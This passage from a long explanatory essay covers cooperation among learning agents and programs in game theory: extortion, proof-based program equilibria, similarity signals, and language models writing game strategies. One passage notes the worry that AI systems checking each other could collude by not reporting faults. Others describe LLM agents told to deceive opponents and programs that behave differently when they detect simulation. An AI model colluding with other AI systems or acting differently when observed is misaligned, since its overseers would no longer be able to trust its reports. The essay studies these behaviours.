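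Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, most of them at Google, argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) that neither method is necessary. They trained small neural networks to play 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each network could see the whole game so far, so it could adapt to its opponent during a game without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). This is called in-context learning.

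Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent. In the other half, it faced a fixed strategy with five randomly chosen probabilities, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent wasn't told which kind of opponent it had. The researchers tried two training methods. The first, A2C, is standard and makes actions more likely if they lead to better results than expected. In the second, called Predictive Policy Improvement, the network learns to predict how games will continue, simulates 15 rounds ahead and favours actions that seem to lead to higher scores.

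With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, on average over ten training runs with different random seeds. They ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues told each agent which fixed strategy it faced or that its opponent was another learner. They also defected when the researchers instead removed the fixed strategies. The first result is another case where extra information lowers everyone's payoff. An agent that knows its opponent from the start doesn't need to work this out during the game, so the other agent has less to influence.

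To find out why the original agents cooperated, the researchers rebuilt the process in steps:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent during a game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt.
3. They took two extortioners from the second step and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and training then reinforced this from one game to the next.

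Two copies of Alice's fixed strategy would end up defecting forever. The extortioners in the third step could escape this because they were still learning. Each one's attempt at extortion rewarded the other for cooperating, and each responded to that reward.

The evidence for the individual steps is weaker than for the overall result. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 1. With Predictive Policy Improvement, the exploiter in the second step earned about 0.9, which was more than its victim earned but no better than mutual cooperation. The A2C exploiter earned about 1.25. With these payoffs, its victim could have averaged at most 0.5, so the exploiter took at least 71% of the total. But its play was irregular, and Weis and colleagues think it may have found a complicated weakness in that particular victim. In the third step, the A2C agents first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned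 to defection, depending on the random seed. That experiment had only five seeds.

### Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma

Weis and colleagues tested one symmetric two-player game, using small networks and simple fixed opponents. They suggest that the same process could produce cooperation among large AI models, which also learn in context and train on varied behaviour, but they didn't test any.

Press and Dyson's algebra applies to every repeated game with two players and two moves, though the strategy it yields sometimes requires impossible probabilities. Even when extortion is possible, it may not be worthwhile. In Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, an extortioner with a factor of 3 can average 3.86 against an adaptive driver, who averages 1.29, but going straight every time yields 4. In the stag hunt, the same factor yields at most 3.82, while both players get 4 by always hunting stag.

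Extortion is more useful in the Prisoner's Dilemma because an adaptive agent there responds to constant defection by defecting. An exploiter therefore has to reward it for cooperating.

Extortion is also possible in larger groups. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* extends the theory to a game in which several subgroups must together contribute enough to reach a target. Voters tended to elect representatives who gave less than their share and left the others to make up the difference.

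### Testing an agent with a trained exploiter

The second step of Weis and colleagues' experiment can also be used as a test. The tester freezes the agent's weights but lets it keep adapting within each game, because an exploiter would take advantage of that adaptation. They then train a new agent against it, rewarded only for its own score, and compare the two agents' gains over mutual defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a perfect exploiter would get the following long-run averages.

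| Frozen agent | Exploiter's average | Agent's average | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 5 | 0 | Others can exploit it without giving anything back |
| Learns the best reply during the game | Up to 4.33 | Just above 1 | Others can extort it |
| Plays tit for tat | 3 | 3 | An exploiter does best by cooperating |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | It is safe from extortion but can't cooperate |

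The tester needs both scores, because the exploiter that earned 0.9 would look harmless without its victim's score for comparison. The agent should also play against fair partners, such as tit for tat and a copy of itself. Without those matches, an agent that never cooperates would pass, as the last row shows.

A first check that takes less compute is to run Press and Dyson's strategies with extortion factors such as 2, 3 and 5, in games long enough for the agent to learn. This won't catch every exploiter. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the strict definition of an extortionate strategy requires an exact algebraic relation between its cooperation probabilities, and a trained exploiter may take most of the gains without satisfying it. Failing to find an exploiter is only weak evidence that the agent is safe, so it makes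 sense to train exploiters with several methods and many random seeds.

An agent that cooperated with its training partners still needs this test. Weis and colleagues trained exploiters against the agent produced in their first step, but not against the agents that had learned to cooperate in the mixed population. Those agents had influenced each other while they were still learning. Once one of them is frozen, a new exploiter can adapt to it without causing any lasting change in it. If the agent will keep learning after release, the tester should also run the exploiter against a copy that is still learning, over enough games for the copy's weights to change.

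## Building agents that cooperate by reading each other's code

Tit for tat resists extortion by responding to the previous round, but there is no previous round if Ann and Ben play the Prisoner's Dilemma only once. They can still cooperate in a program game, where each submits a program that can read the other's.

Each program outputs a move, and the players get the ordinary game's payoffs for those two moves. A program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, is a set of programs in which no player could do better by submitting a different program.

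Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, because no program Ann could submit would get her more than 1 against one that defects regardless of its input. Letting programs read each other therefore adds better equilibria to the Prisoner's Dilemma without removing the bad one. Some of these better equilibria are much more robust than others.

### Cooperating only with exact copies

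The simplest cooperative program compares texts.

```
CopyBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code is identical to mine:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

If both players submit CopyBot, the texts match and each player gets 3. If Ben submits anything else, Ann's CopyBot defects and he gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) found this solution, and Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz presented it again. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz also proved that similar programs can sustain many other outcomes, so the players still have to choose an outcome.

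Now suppose Ben adds a comment to his copy, such as "last edited on Tuesday". The comment doesn't change what the program does, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each player gets 1. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) notes that the same thing happens if one player writes in C++ and the other in Python.

If Ann gave her program a list of other programs to cooperate with, she would have to work out in advance which ones belong on it, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. They wanted a program that could work out for itself which programs to cooperate with.

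### Cooperating when there is a proof

Their program FairBot looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it.

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent cooperates with FairBot:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, which can express facts about programs because any program can be encoded as a number. If the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, since it cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent will too.

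Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is hard to see because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has any instruction to go first, so both searches seem bound to fail. Critch reports that he has seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists answer whether two FairBots cooperate, and all of them got it wrong at first.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P mean "P has a proof", and let ⊢ P mean "the axioms prove P". The theorem states:

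**If ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.**

In words, if the axioms prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true", then they also prove P. This is surprising because the quoted statement sounds harmless for any P. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. If the axioms could prove that statement about the Riemann hypothesis, they would also prove the hypothesis, even if it were false.

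When two FairBots play each other, their code makes the harmless-sounding statement provable. Let A be the statement that Ann's FairBot cooperates with Ben's, and B the statement that Ben's cooperates with Ann's.

1. If A has a proof, Ben's FairBot cooperates, so □A → B.
2. If B has a proof, Ann's FairBot cooperates, so □B → A.
3. If "A and B" has a proof, then A has one and B has one. By steps 1 and 2, both statements are then true, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
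4. The axioms can prove step 3, because it follows from the code. By Löb's theorem, they therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each FairBot has the proof it needs, so both cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. The argument doesn't require the two programs to have identical text, so it still works if Ben adds a comment or writes his FairBot in another language. The two programs can also search for proofs from different axioms, within limits.

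### Proofs of limited length

A search through every possible proof might never end, so a computer can't run FairBot as described. Critch's version, FairBot_k, checks all proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent will cooperate. Löb's theorem doesn't cover this version, because a proof might exist but be longer than k characters.

Critch therefore proved a version for proofs of limited length. Let □ₙP mean "P has a proof of at most n characters". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough.

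**If ⊢ for all k, (□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)), then for some number K, ⊢ for all k > K, p(k).**

To apply the theorem to FairBot_k, let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with a copy of itself" and let f(k) be k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. The theorem then implies that two copies cooperate whenever k is large enough. If k is too small, both searches fail and both programs defect. The two players can use different limits, as long as both are large enough.

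### Not cooperating with everyone

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets 3 when it could have gotten 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit such opponents. It adds a second test that uses DefectBot, a program that always defects.

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
    and a proof that opponent defects against DefectBot:
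        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes both tests, as does another PrudentBot.

The second proof needs stronger axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it can't find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic contains no contradiction, since anything follows from a contradiction. Peano arithmetic can't prove this about itself, so PrudentBot adds it as an axiom for the second proof.

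### Copying a simulation

Proofs may be hard to find if the opponent is a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. It is easier to run the opponent's program and see what it does, but two programs that simply simulate each other never finish. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a solution he calls the ε-grounded FairBot, which we shorten to EpsilonBot.

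```
EpsilonBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run opponent's program against EpsilonBot
        make the same move
```

Suppose both players submit EpsilonBot with ε set to 0.05. Each program in the chain of simulations has a 5% chance of cooperating outright instead of starting another simulation, so the chain is certain to end. It has 1/ε = 20 levels on average and exceeds 100 levels about 0.6% of the time. The last program cooperates and each program above it copies that move, so both players get 3 every time.

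DefectBot does better against EpsilonBot than against FairBot. EpsilonBot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies DefectBot's defection, so DefectBot earns 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε on average. When ε is 0.05, DefectBot earns 1.2, far less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, and EpsilonBot earns 0.95.

A larger ε shortens the chain but makes defection more rewarding. An opponent that defects occasionally is a stricter test than DefectBot, because it may cooperate when EpsilonBot simulates it and then defect in the actual game. With ε at 0.4, DefectBot earns only 2.6, but an opponent that defects one time in six earns about 3.02. With these payoffs, cooperating is the best reply only if ε is at most 1/3. Oesterheld's limit is 2/3, because in his version of the game exploiting a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5.

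### Which programs cooperate with each other

Ann and Ben may choose different methods without consulting each other. Oesterheld showed that FairBot, EpsilonBot and a slightly modified PrudentBot all cooperate with one another. A program by Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too", also cooperates with all three. Any two of these four programs form a program equilibrium, provided ε is small enough. CopyBot doesn't cooperate with any of them.

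The proof for FairBot and EpsilonBot uses Löb's theorem again. Let Q be the statement that EpsilonBot cooperates with FairBot. If Q has a proof, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, EpsilonBot does too, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. So if Q has a proof, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q therefore has a proof.

PrudentBot needs modifying because its second test requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, and EpsilonBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with at least a set minimum probability. If ε is 0.05, that minimum must be 95% or lower for EpsilonBot to pass.

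The table shows what each program earns on average, with no limit on the length of proofs.

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a copy with a comment added | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyBot | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| EpsilonBot (ε = 0.05) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |

### Simulation with three players

With three players, the obvious extension of EpsilonBot is to simulate both opponents. Each simulation then starts two more unless it happens to cooperate outright, so the number of simulations tends to grow without bound. If ε is below 1/2, the process ends with probability ε/(1 − ε), so with ε at 0.05 it runs forever about 95% of the time.

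In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can avoid this by simulating one randomly chosen opponent and copying its move. This works because defecting punishes everyone, so the program doesn't have to identify who defected first. It does have to in other games, such as one that Cooper and colleagues describe. In that game, two players can each either give 3 to everybody, themselves included, or take 8 for themselves. The third player can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If the third player's program simulates one of the two and that player defects, the program can't determine whether the player defected first or was punishing the other.

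Their solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program's level is the count of numbers before the first one below ε. At level zero, a program moves immediately. At any higher level, it first runs all the programs with the start of the list cut off, which puts them at lower levels, and then responds to the history of moves it has seen. The process ends because the levels keep falling, but it can take an extremely long time unless the programs store their results, since they would otherwise repeat the same simulations.

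With a shared list, these programs can sustain nearly everything that Tennenholtz's can. Without one, they can't, as Cooper and colleagues show with a game about three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If some defect while the rest cooperate, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing.
- If two or more hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the remaining pirate does. A single lawyer can't stop a defector.

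Suppose the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. The others can punish it most severely by both hiring lawyers. But each can detect the deviation at most three quarters of the time, and because they share no random numbers, they can't make sure they detect it on the same occasions. The first pirate averages 10.75 if they respond with lawyers and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting, both more than the 10 it would get by cooperating. A longer version of this argument rules out stable full cooperation for any programs that use each other's code only by running it, if they share no random numbers and can't punish by refusing to halt.

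### A match settled by swapping labels

In 2022, Critch, Dennis and Russell listed several pairs of programs for which nobody knew the result of a match. One pair was DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which is FairBot with a limit on proof length, and CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection").

```
CupodBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof of at most k characters
    that opponent defects against CupodBot:
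        defect
    else:
        cooperate
```

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of k. With the usual payoffs, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0.

Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. So DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates if and only if CupodBot finds a proof that DupocBot defects.

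If both searches succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. DupocBot would then have proved a false statement, that CupodBot cooperates, but the axioms prove only true statements. Both searches must therefore fail, and each program plays its default move.

This result depends on how the proof system represents the two moves. Duclaux and colleagues built theirs to treat the labels identically. In a system that favoured one label, a proof might become longer after the swap, and the argument would fail.

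The same swap shows why the default move matters so much. Two DupocBots cooperate if k is large enough, so two CupodBots with the same k must both defect. CupodBot therefore does worse against itself than DupocBot does, even though it sounds more trusting.

Duclaux and colleagues also corrected an earlier claim about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch, Dennis and Russell had stated that this program cooperates with CooperateBot, but it defects against every program once its proof limit is large enough. The statement it tries to prove is equivalent to "I defect or my opponent defects", so a proof that the program defects would also prove this statement and make the program defect. By Löb's theorem, a proof that the program defects therefore exists, whatever the opponent does.

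Mistakes like this are easy to make in self-referential arguments, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code in about two months. Readers can rely on the proofs without trusting the agents once they have checked that ten basic definitions mean what they are supposed to mean.

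The Lean proofs settle 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on an open question about how long a proof must be to show that a proof search with a given length limit fails. The same question affects PrudentBot when its proofs are limited to k characters. It can pass another PrudentBot on the second test only if it can prove, within that limit, that a search through proofs of up to k characters fails. Nobody knows whether it can, so it is also unknown whether two such PrudentBots cooperate.

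The researchers then used eight programs to simulate populations in which programs that score well become more common. Every population they tried ended up cooperating fully, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. They had to assume the outcomes of two of the unsettled pairings, and when they assumed the opposite outcomes, 95.9% of the populations reached full cooperation. The result also depended on the choice of programs, with a figure of 97.5% for a set of ten.

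Outsiders don't always want this kind of cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI systems used to check one another's work could cooperate by agreeing not to report faults.

### Programs written by language models

FairBot and its relatives are programs that people designed for one game. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write such strategies themselves.

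The researchers first gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code and 84.2% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in it with meaningless strings. Working step by step helped a great deal. Mistral Small's accuracy, for example, rose from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. Models made more mistakes on strategies that randomise.

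Even the best model misjudged about one strategy in eight. The test was also easier than a program game in one respect, because the opponent was always the same simple program, CooperateBot. Predicting how a strategy treats CooperateBot doesn't show how it would treat a program that reads the strategy's code.

In the second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play ten-round games against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code. After each game, the agents saw each other's programs and the results, then wrote new programs for the next one. They did this ten times in each run, and there were ten runs for each pairing. The programs played either the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other player's colour,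 the other player loses 2.

The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped. They then used GPT-4o to classify the agents' programs. By this classification, the deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they made much use of feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead the opponent. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied their opponent's approach. One deceptive agent in the Coin Game wrote a program that simulated a greedy reply to each possible move and chose the move with the best result.

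The deceptive and payoff-maximising agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately, and the deceptive agents did little better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to model a population in which successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the payoff-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

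These results are weaker evidence about one-shot games. The programs used their opponent's code most in the first game, and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler over time and moved towards variants of tit for tat. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from responding to earlier moves, which a one-shot game doesn't allow. The game-playing results also come from a single 2025 model, and another model judged the strategies.

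### How failures show

A tester can check a program for brittleness by pairing it with a rewritten version of itself, with comments added, variables renamed or the code translated into another language, and seeing whether the score falls from 3 to 1. With a proof-based program, a fall doesn't necessarily mean that the method is brittle, because the rewriting may have made the shortest proof longer than k, in which case a higher limit restores cooperation. But Critch's theorem doesn't specify how high the limit has to be, so a program that still defects after several increases might cooperate after one more.

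A program that never halts is hard to tell apart from a slow one, since even EpsilonBot sometimes needs hundreds of levels. The tester therefore has to set a limit and decide what happens when a program reaches it. If the program defects, every program above it in the chain copies the defection. With ε at 0.05 and a limit of 100 levels, two EpsilonBots playing each other would each defect in about 0.6% of games. If the program cooperates instead, an opponent could exploit it by stalling until the limit and then defecting.

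A program that simulates its opponent is exploitable if some opponent can earn more against it than by cooperating. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which Ann has $3 to keep or send to Ben. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and Ben either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose Ann's program runs Ben's once and sends the money only if his program returns the $4 in the simulation. If Ben's program keeps everything a quarter of the time, at random, it averages $2.25, compared with $2 if it always returns the $4. If Ann's program instead runs his twice and sends the money only if his program returns the $4 both times, the same strategy averages about $1.69, so Ben does better by always returning the $4.

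Running more simulations doesn't help if Ben's program can tell when it is being simulated, because it can cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game. Cooper and colleagues prevent this by giving simulated programs the same kind of input as programs in the real game. A tester can check other simulators by comparing how often an opponent cooperates in simulation and in actual play. If the rate is reliably higher in simulation, the opponent has probably found a way to tell the two apart.

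## Cooperating when prediction is only partial

FairBot cooperates only when it can prove from its opponent's code that the opponent will cooperate with it. Most agents have weaker evidence about each other, such as a track record, a shared designer or the results of a few tests. This can still support cooperation, but how much evidence an agent needs depends on the payoffs and on what it thinks its own choice indicates about the other agent.

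### How close a match is close enough

Suppose Ann and Ben play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and Ann thinks there is a probability a that Ben will make the same choice as she does. If she cooperates, she gets 3 when they match and 0 when they don't, so her expected payoff is 3a. If she defects, she gets 1 when they match and 5 when they don't, so her expected payoff is 5 − 4a. By this reckoning, she should cooperate if a is above 5/7, or about 71%.

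The threshold changes with the payoffs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of the game in which cooperating gives the other player G and defecting gives oneself 1, so the possible payoffs are G + 1, G, 1 and 0. Cooperating is then better if a is above (G + 1)/(2G), which is 2/3 when G is 3 and barely more than one half when G is 1,000. When G is 1,000, the payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem in thousands of dollars, with the other player's gift corresponding to the closed box and the 1 to the open box. Steven Brams and the philosopher David Lewis both pointed out this resemblance in the 1970s.

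In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, Ben is an exact copy of Ann in the same situation, so a is 1. Ann expects 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote about such cases in *Scientific American* in 1983, called this kind of reasoning superrational. He argued that if a symmetric problem has one rational answer, all rational players will reach it, so each should choose the answer that is best when everybody chooses it.

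This argument persuades people who treat their own choice as evidence of the other player's, as evidential decision theory does. A causal decision theorist objects that Ann's choice has no effect on Ben's, so defecting is better for her whichever move he makes. The causal decision theorist can accept that if Ann is going to cooperate, Ben will too, but denies that he would have defected if she had. Functional decision theory recommends cooperating with an exact copy, because the same decision procedure produces both choices.

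Even for someone who accepts the evidential argument, a high rate of matching isn't enough to justify cooperating. If Ann and Ben each cooperate 90% of the time, independently, they match 82% of the time, well above 5/7, but her choice is no evidence about his. She needs to compare the probability p that he cooperates if she does with the probability r that he cooperates if she defects. Cooperating is better only if 3p is greater than 1 + 4r. Here both probabilities are 0.9, so she expects 2.7 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting.

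Some psychologists have suggested that people cooperate in one-shot games because they take their own choice as a sign of what the other person will do. If so, the choices people make in Newcomb's problem should correlate with those they make in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two of the studies that Oesterheld and colleagues review found strong correlations, though one of these found none in a separate test, and a third study found none. Several studies did find that people cooperate more with those who resemble them, but there are other possible explanations for this.

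### Policies that respond to similarity

The dispute largely disappears if Ann chooses a policy in advance and Ben's policy can respond to it. Oesterheld and colleagues study a game in which two principals each submit a policy to play for them. Each policy receives a single number before it moves, a noisy measure of how different the two policies are. If Ann changes her policy, she changes the number that Ben's policy receives, and a causal decision theorist has to take that effect into account.

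In their simplest example, each player's policy is a threshold. The player cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than its threshold, and defects otherwise. The number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn independently for each player.

Suppose Ben's threshold is 1. If Ann's is also 1, the gap is zero and both always cooperate. If she lowers hers to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1. Ben then cooperates when the noise is at most 0.9, and Ann cooperates when it is at most 0.8. Her cooperation falls twice as fast as his because the gap has widened and her threshold has also dropped.

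| Ann's threshold | Ann cooperates | Ben cooperates | Ann's average with payoffs 4, 3, 1, 0 | Ann's average with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 | 3.08 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 | 3.13 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 | 3 |

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 (G = 3), Ann loses by lowering her threshold, so full cooperation is an equilibrium. In this setting, any shared threshold above 0 and up to 1 is an equilibrium if G is at least 2. Thresholds of 0 or less, where both players always defect, are also equilibria.

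With the usual payoffs, full cooperation isn't stable under this signal, because defecting against a cooperator gains 2 instead of 1. Shared thresholds are stable only up to 2/3, where both players cooperate two thirds of the time and average about 2.56. Doubling the weight of the gap in the signal would make full cooperation stable again, because Ben's cooperation would then fall by two points for every three that Ann's fell, just enough to remove her gain.

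More noise doesn't necessarily make cooperation harder, because if the noise doubles, the principals can double their thresholds and get the same results. The shape of its distribution matters more. If the noise has no upper limit, no equilibrium involves full cooperation. If it follows a bell curve and G is 2, the players cooperate at most half the time.

### What one number can sustain

A well-chosen signal consisting of a single number can support as many outcomes as full access to code. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself. Their proof uses an artificial signal that is 0 if the players submit the two policies required for the outcome and 1 if either deviates. Each required policy punishes the other player when the signal is 1. Such a signal may classify two different policies as alike and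 two identical ones as different.

Fewer outcomes are possible in equilibrium when the signal is more natural. Suppose the signal treats the players symmetrically, is lowest for exact copies, and reveals little about policies that are very different. Suppose also that the game is symmetric and each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. Then the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them. Roughly, this is because a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy instead.

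The game with payoffs G + 1, G, 1 and 0 meets these conditions, but the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 doesn't, because the gain from defecting depends on the other player's move. The signal's symmetry also matters. If Ben's policy occasionally mistakes a copy for a stranger and defects, while Ann's always recognises one, Ben averages more than Ann because his information is worse.

### Can learning agents find these policies?

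Oesterheld and colleagues designed a game in which cooperating was itself complicated. Each player was a neural network with about 9,000 parameters. It had to approximate one mathematical function to cooperate and another to defect, and it could also do something in between. Each player scored −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected. The networks took turns adjusting their parameters to score better against each other.

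When the networks started out random, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. A policy of cooperating only with similar policies helps a player only if the other player has one too, so neither network would have gained by developing it first.

In 28 other runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. Each network learned to cooperate when the difference was small and to move towards defection as the difference grew. The networks cooperated almost fully after this stage, but they quickly lost part of that cooperation when they trained against each other. Of the 28 runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation. Across all 28, the average payoff was about −2.77, and the two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average.

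The researchers also tried opponent shaping, in which each network accounts for how the other learns. It sometimes produced similar policies without the preparatory training, but none of the 128 combinations of settings they tested was nearly as reliable.

### Acting on a belief about the other program

Duclaux and colleagues model another form of partial knowledge, in which a program receives a probability for each program its opponent might be. It adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed level of caution. Suppose the level is 80% and DupocBot is given a 50% chance of facing another DupocBot, 35% CooperateBot and 15% DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, which total 85%, so it cooperates. If the opponent is DefectBot, DupocBot gets 0, which can't happen when it reads its opponent's code.

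Some beliefs don't help players cooperate. Suppose each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the other player but makes any move the player likes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when players don't randomise over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game when players don't randomise over moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect, because neither program can reward cooperation if it can't distinguish a cooperator from a defector.

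Testing a program on a fixed list of inputs leaves this kind of loophole, because the owner can change how the program behaves on every other input.

The researchers then varied how much the signal revealed about the opponent. They used eight programs and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, which are the G = 3 payoffs minus 1. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed. One family of signals was based on differences in the programs' behavior and the other on differences in their code.

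At each level of caution, full cooperation became possible at a critical transparency and remained possible above it. With a caution of 0.5, the critical value was 0.14 for signals about behaviour and 0.07 for signals about code. With a caution of 0.8 and signals about behaviour, both players defected in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation was an equilibrium at 0.48. When programs required certainty, full cooperation was possible only at full transparency.

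The same critical value determined the long-run outcome in simulated populations where successful programs spread. Every population at or above it reached full cooperation. Below it, most populations settled on mutual defection, and the rest, in a few narrow ranges of low transparency, cycled without settling.

These sharp thresholds come from a small library of programs, and the researchers chose the level of caution. The results also assume particular outcomes for the pairings that depend on the unsettled question about proof length. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues don't prove that more transparency always helps. It can expose deviations, but it also changes the information the programs receive and therefore what they do.

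### Disclosing a secret on condition

Two agents may know each other's policies and still fail to agree because one has private information. Suppose Ann and Ben lead countries that dispute territory worth 100, and a war would reduce each leader's payoff by 10. Ben is equally likely to be strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance. A war is therefore worth 60 to him if he is strong and 20 if he is weak. Ann can make one offer, and Ben accepts if it is at least as good as fighting.

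If she offers 60, Ben always accepts and she keeps 40. If she offers 20, a weak Ben accepts and she keeps 80, but a strong Ben fights, which is worth 20 to her. The lower offer gets her 50 on average, so she makes it, and they go to war half the time.

A strong Ben could prove his strength by letting Ann inspect his forces. But suppose she would learn enough from the inspection to cut his chance of winning to 40%. War would then be worth only 30 to him, so she could offer him 30 and keep 70. He does better by refusing the inspection and fighting.

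In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton consider agents that can set conditions on disclosing information. Ben, for example, could commit to letting Ann inspect his forces only if she is bound to offer 65 if he proves to be strong, and not to exploit anything else she learns. A strong Ben then gets 65 instead of 60, and Ann gets 35 instead of 20. She can still offer 20 if he discloses nothing, so a weak Ben is no worse off than before.

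The condition protects Ben only if he can verify that Ann's commitment is binding before he discloses anything. Without a binding commitment, she would be tempted to take the 70. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues point out in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) that DiGiovanni and Clifton's mechanism requires agents to reveal their source code, which may be impractical.

### Commitments that bind only if everyone accepts

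Zhu and colleagues propose a procedure that doesn't require agents to see each other's policies. Each agent proposes an action for itself. The agents then see all the proposals, and each accepts or rejects the joint plan. The plan binds them all if everyone accepts it; otherwise, they all choose freely.

Suppose Ann and Ben have both proposed to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both accept this plan, each gets 3. If either refuses, both are free to defect and get 1. Accepting can't hurt Ann, because she isn't bound unless Ben is too. Proposing cooperation is also safe, since she can reject the plan if he proposes to defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection. If Ben rejects every plan and defects, Ann does best by defecting too.

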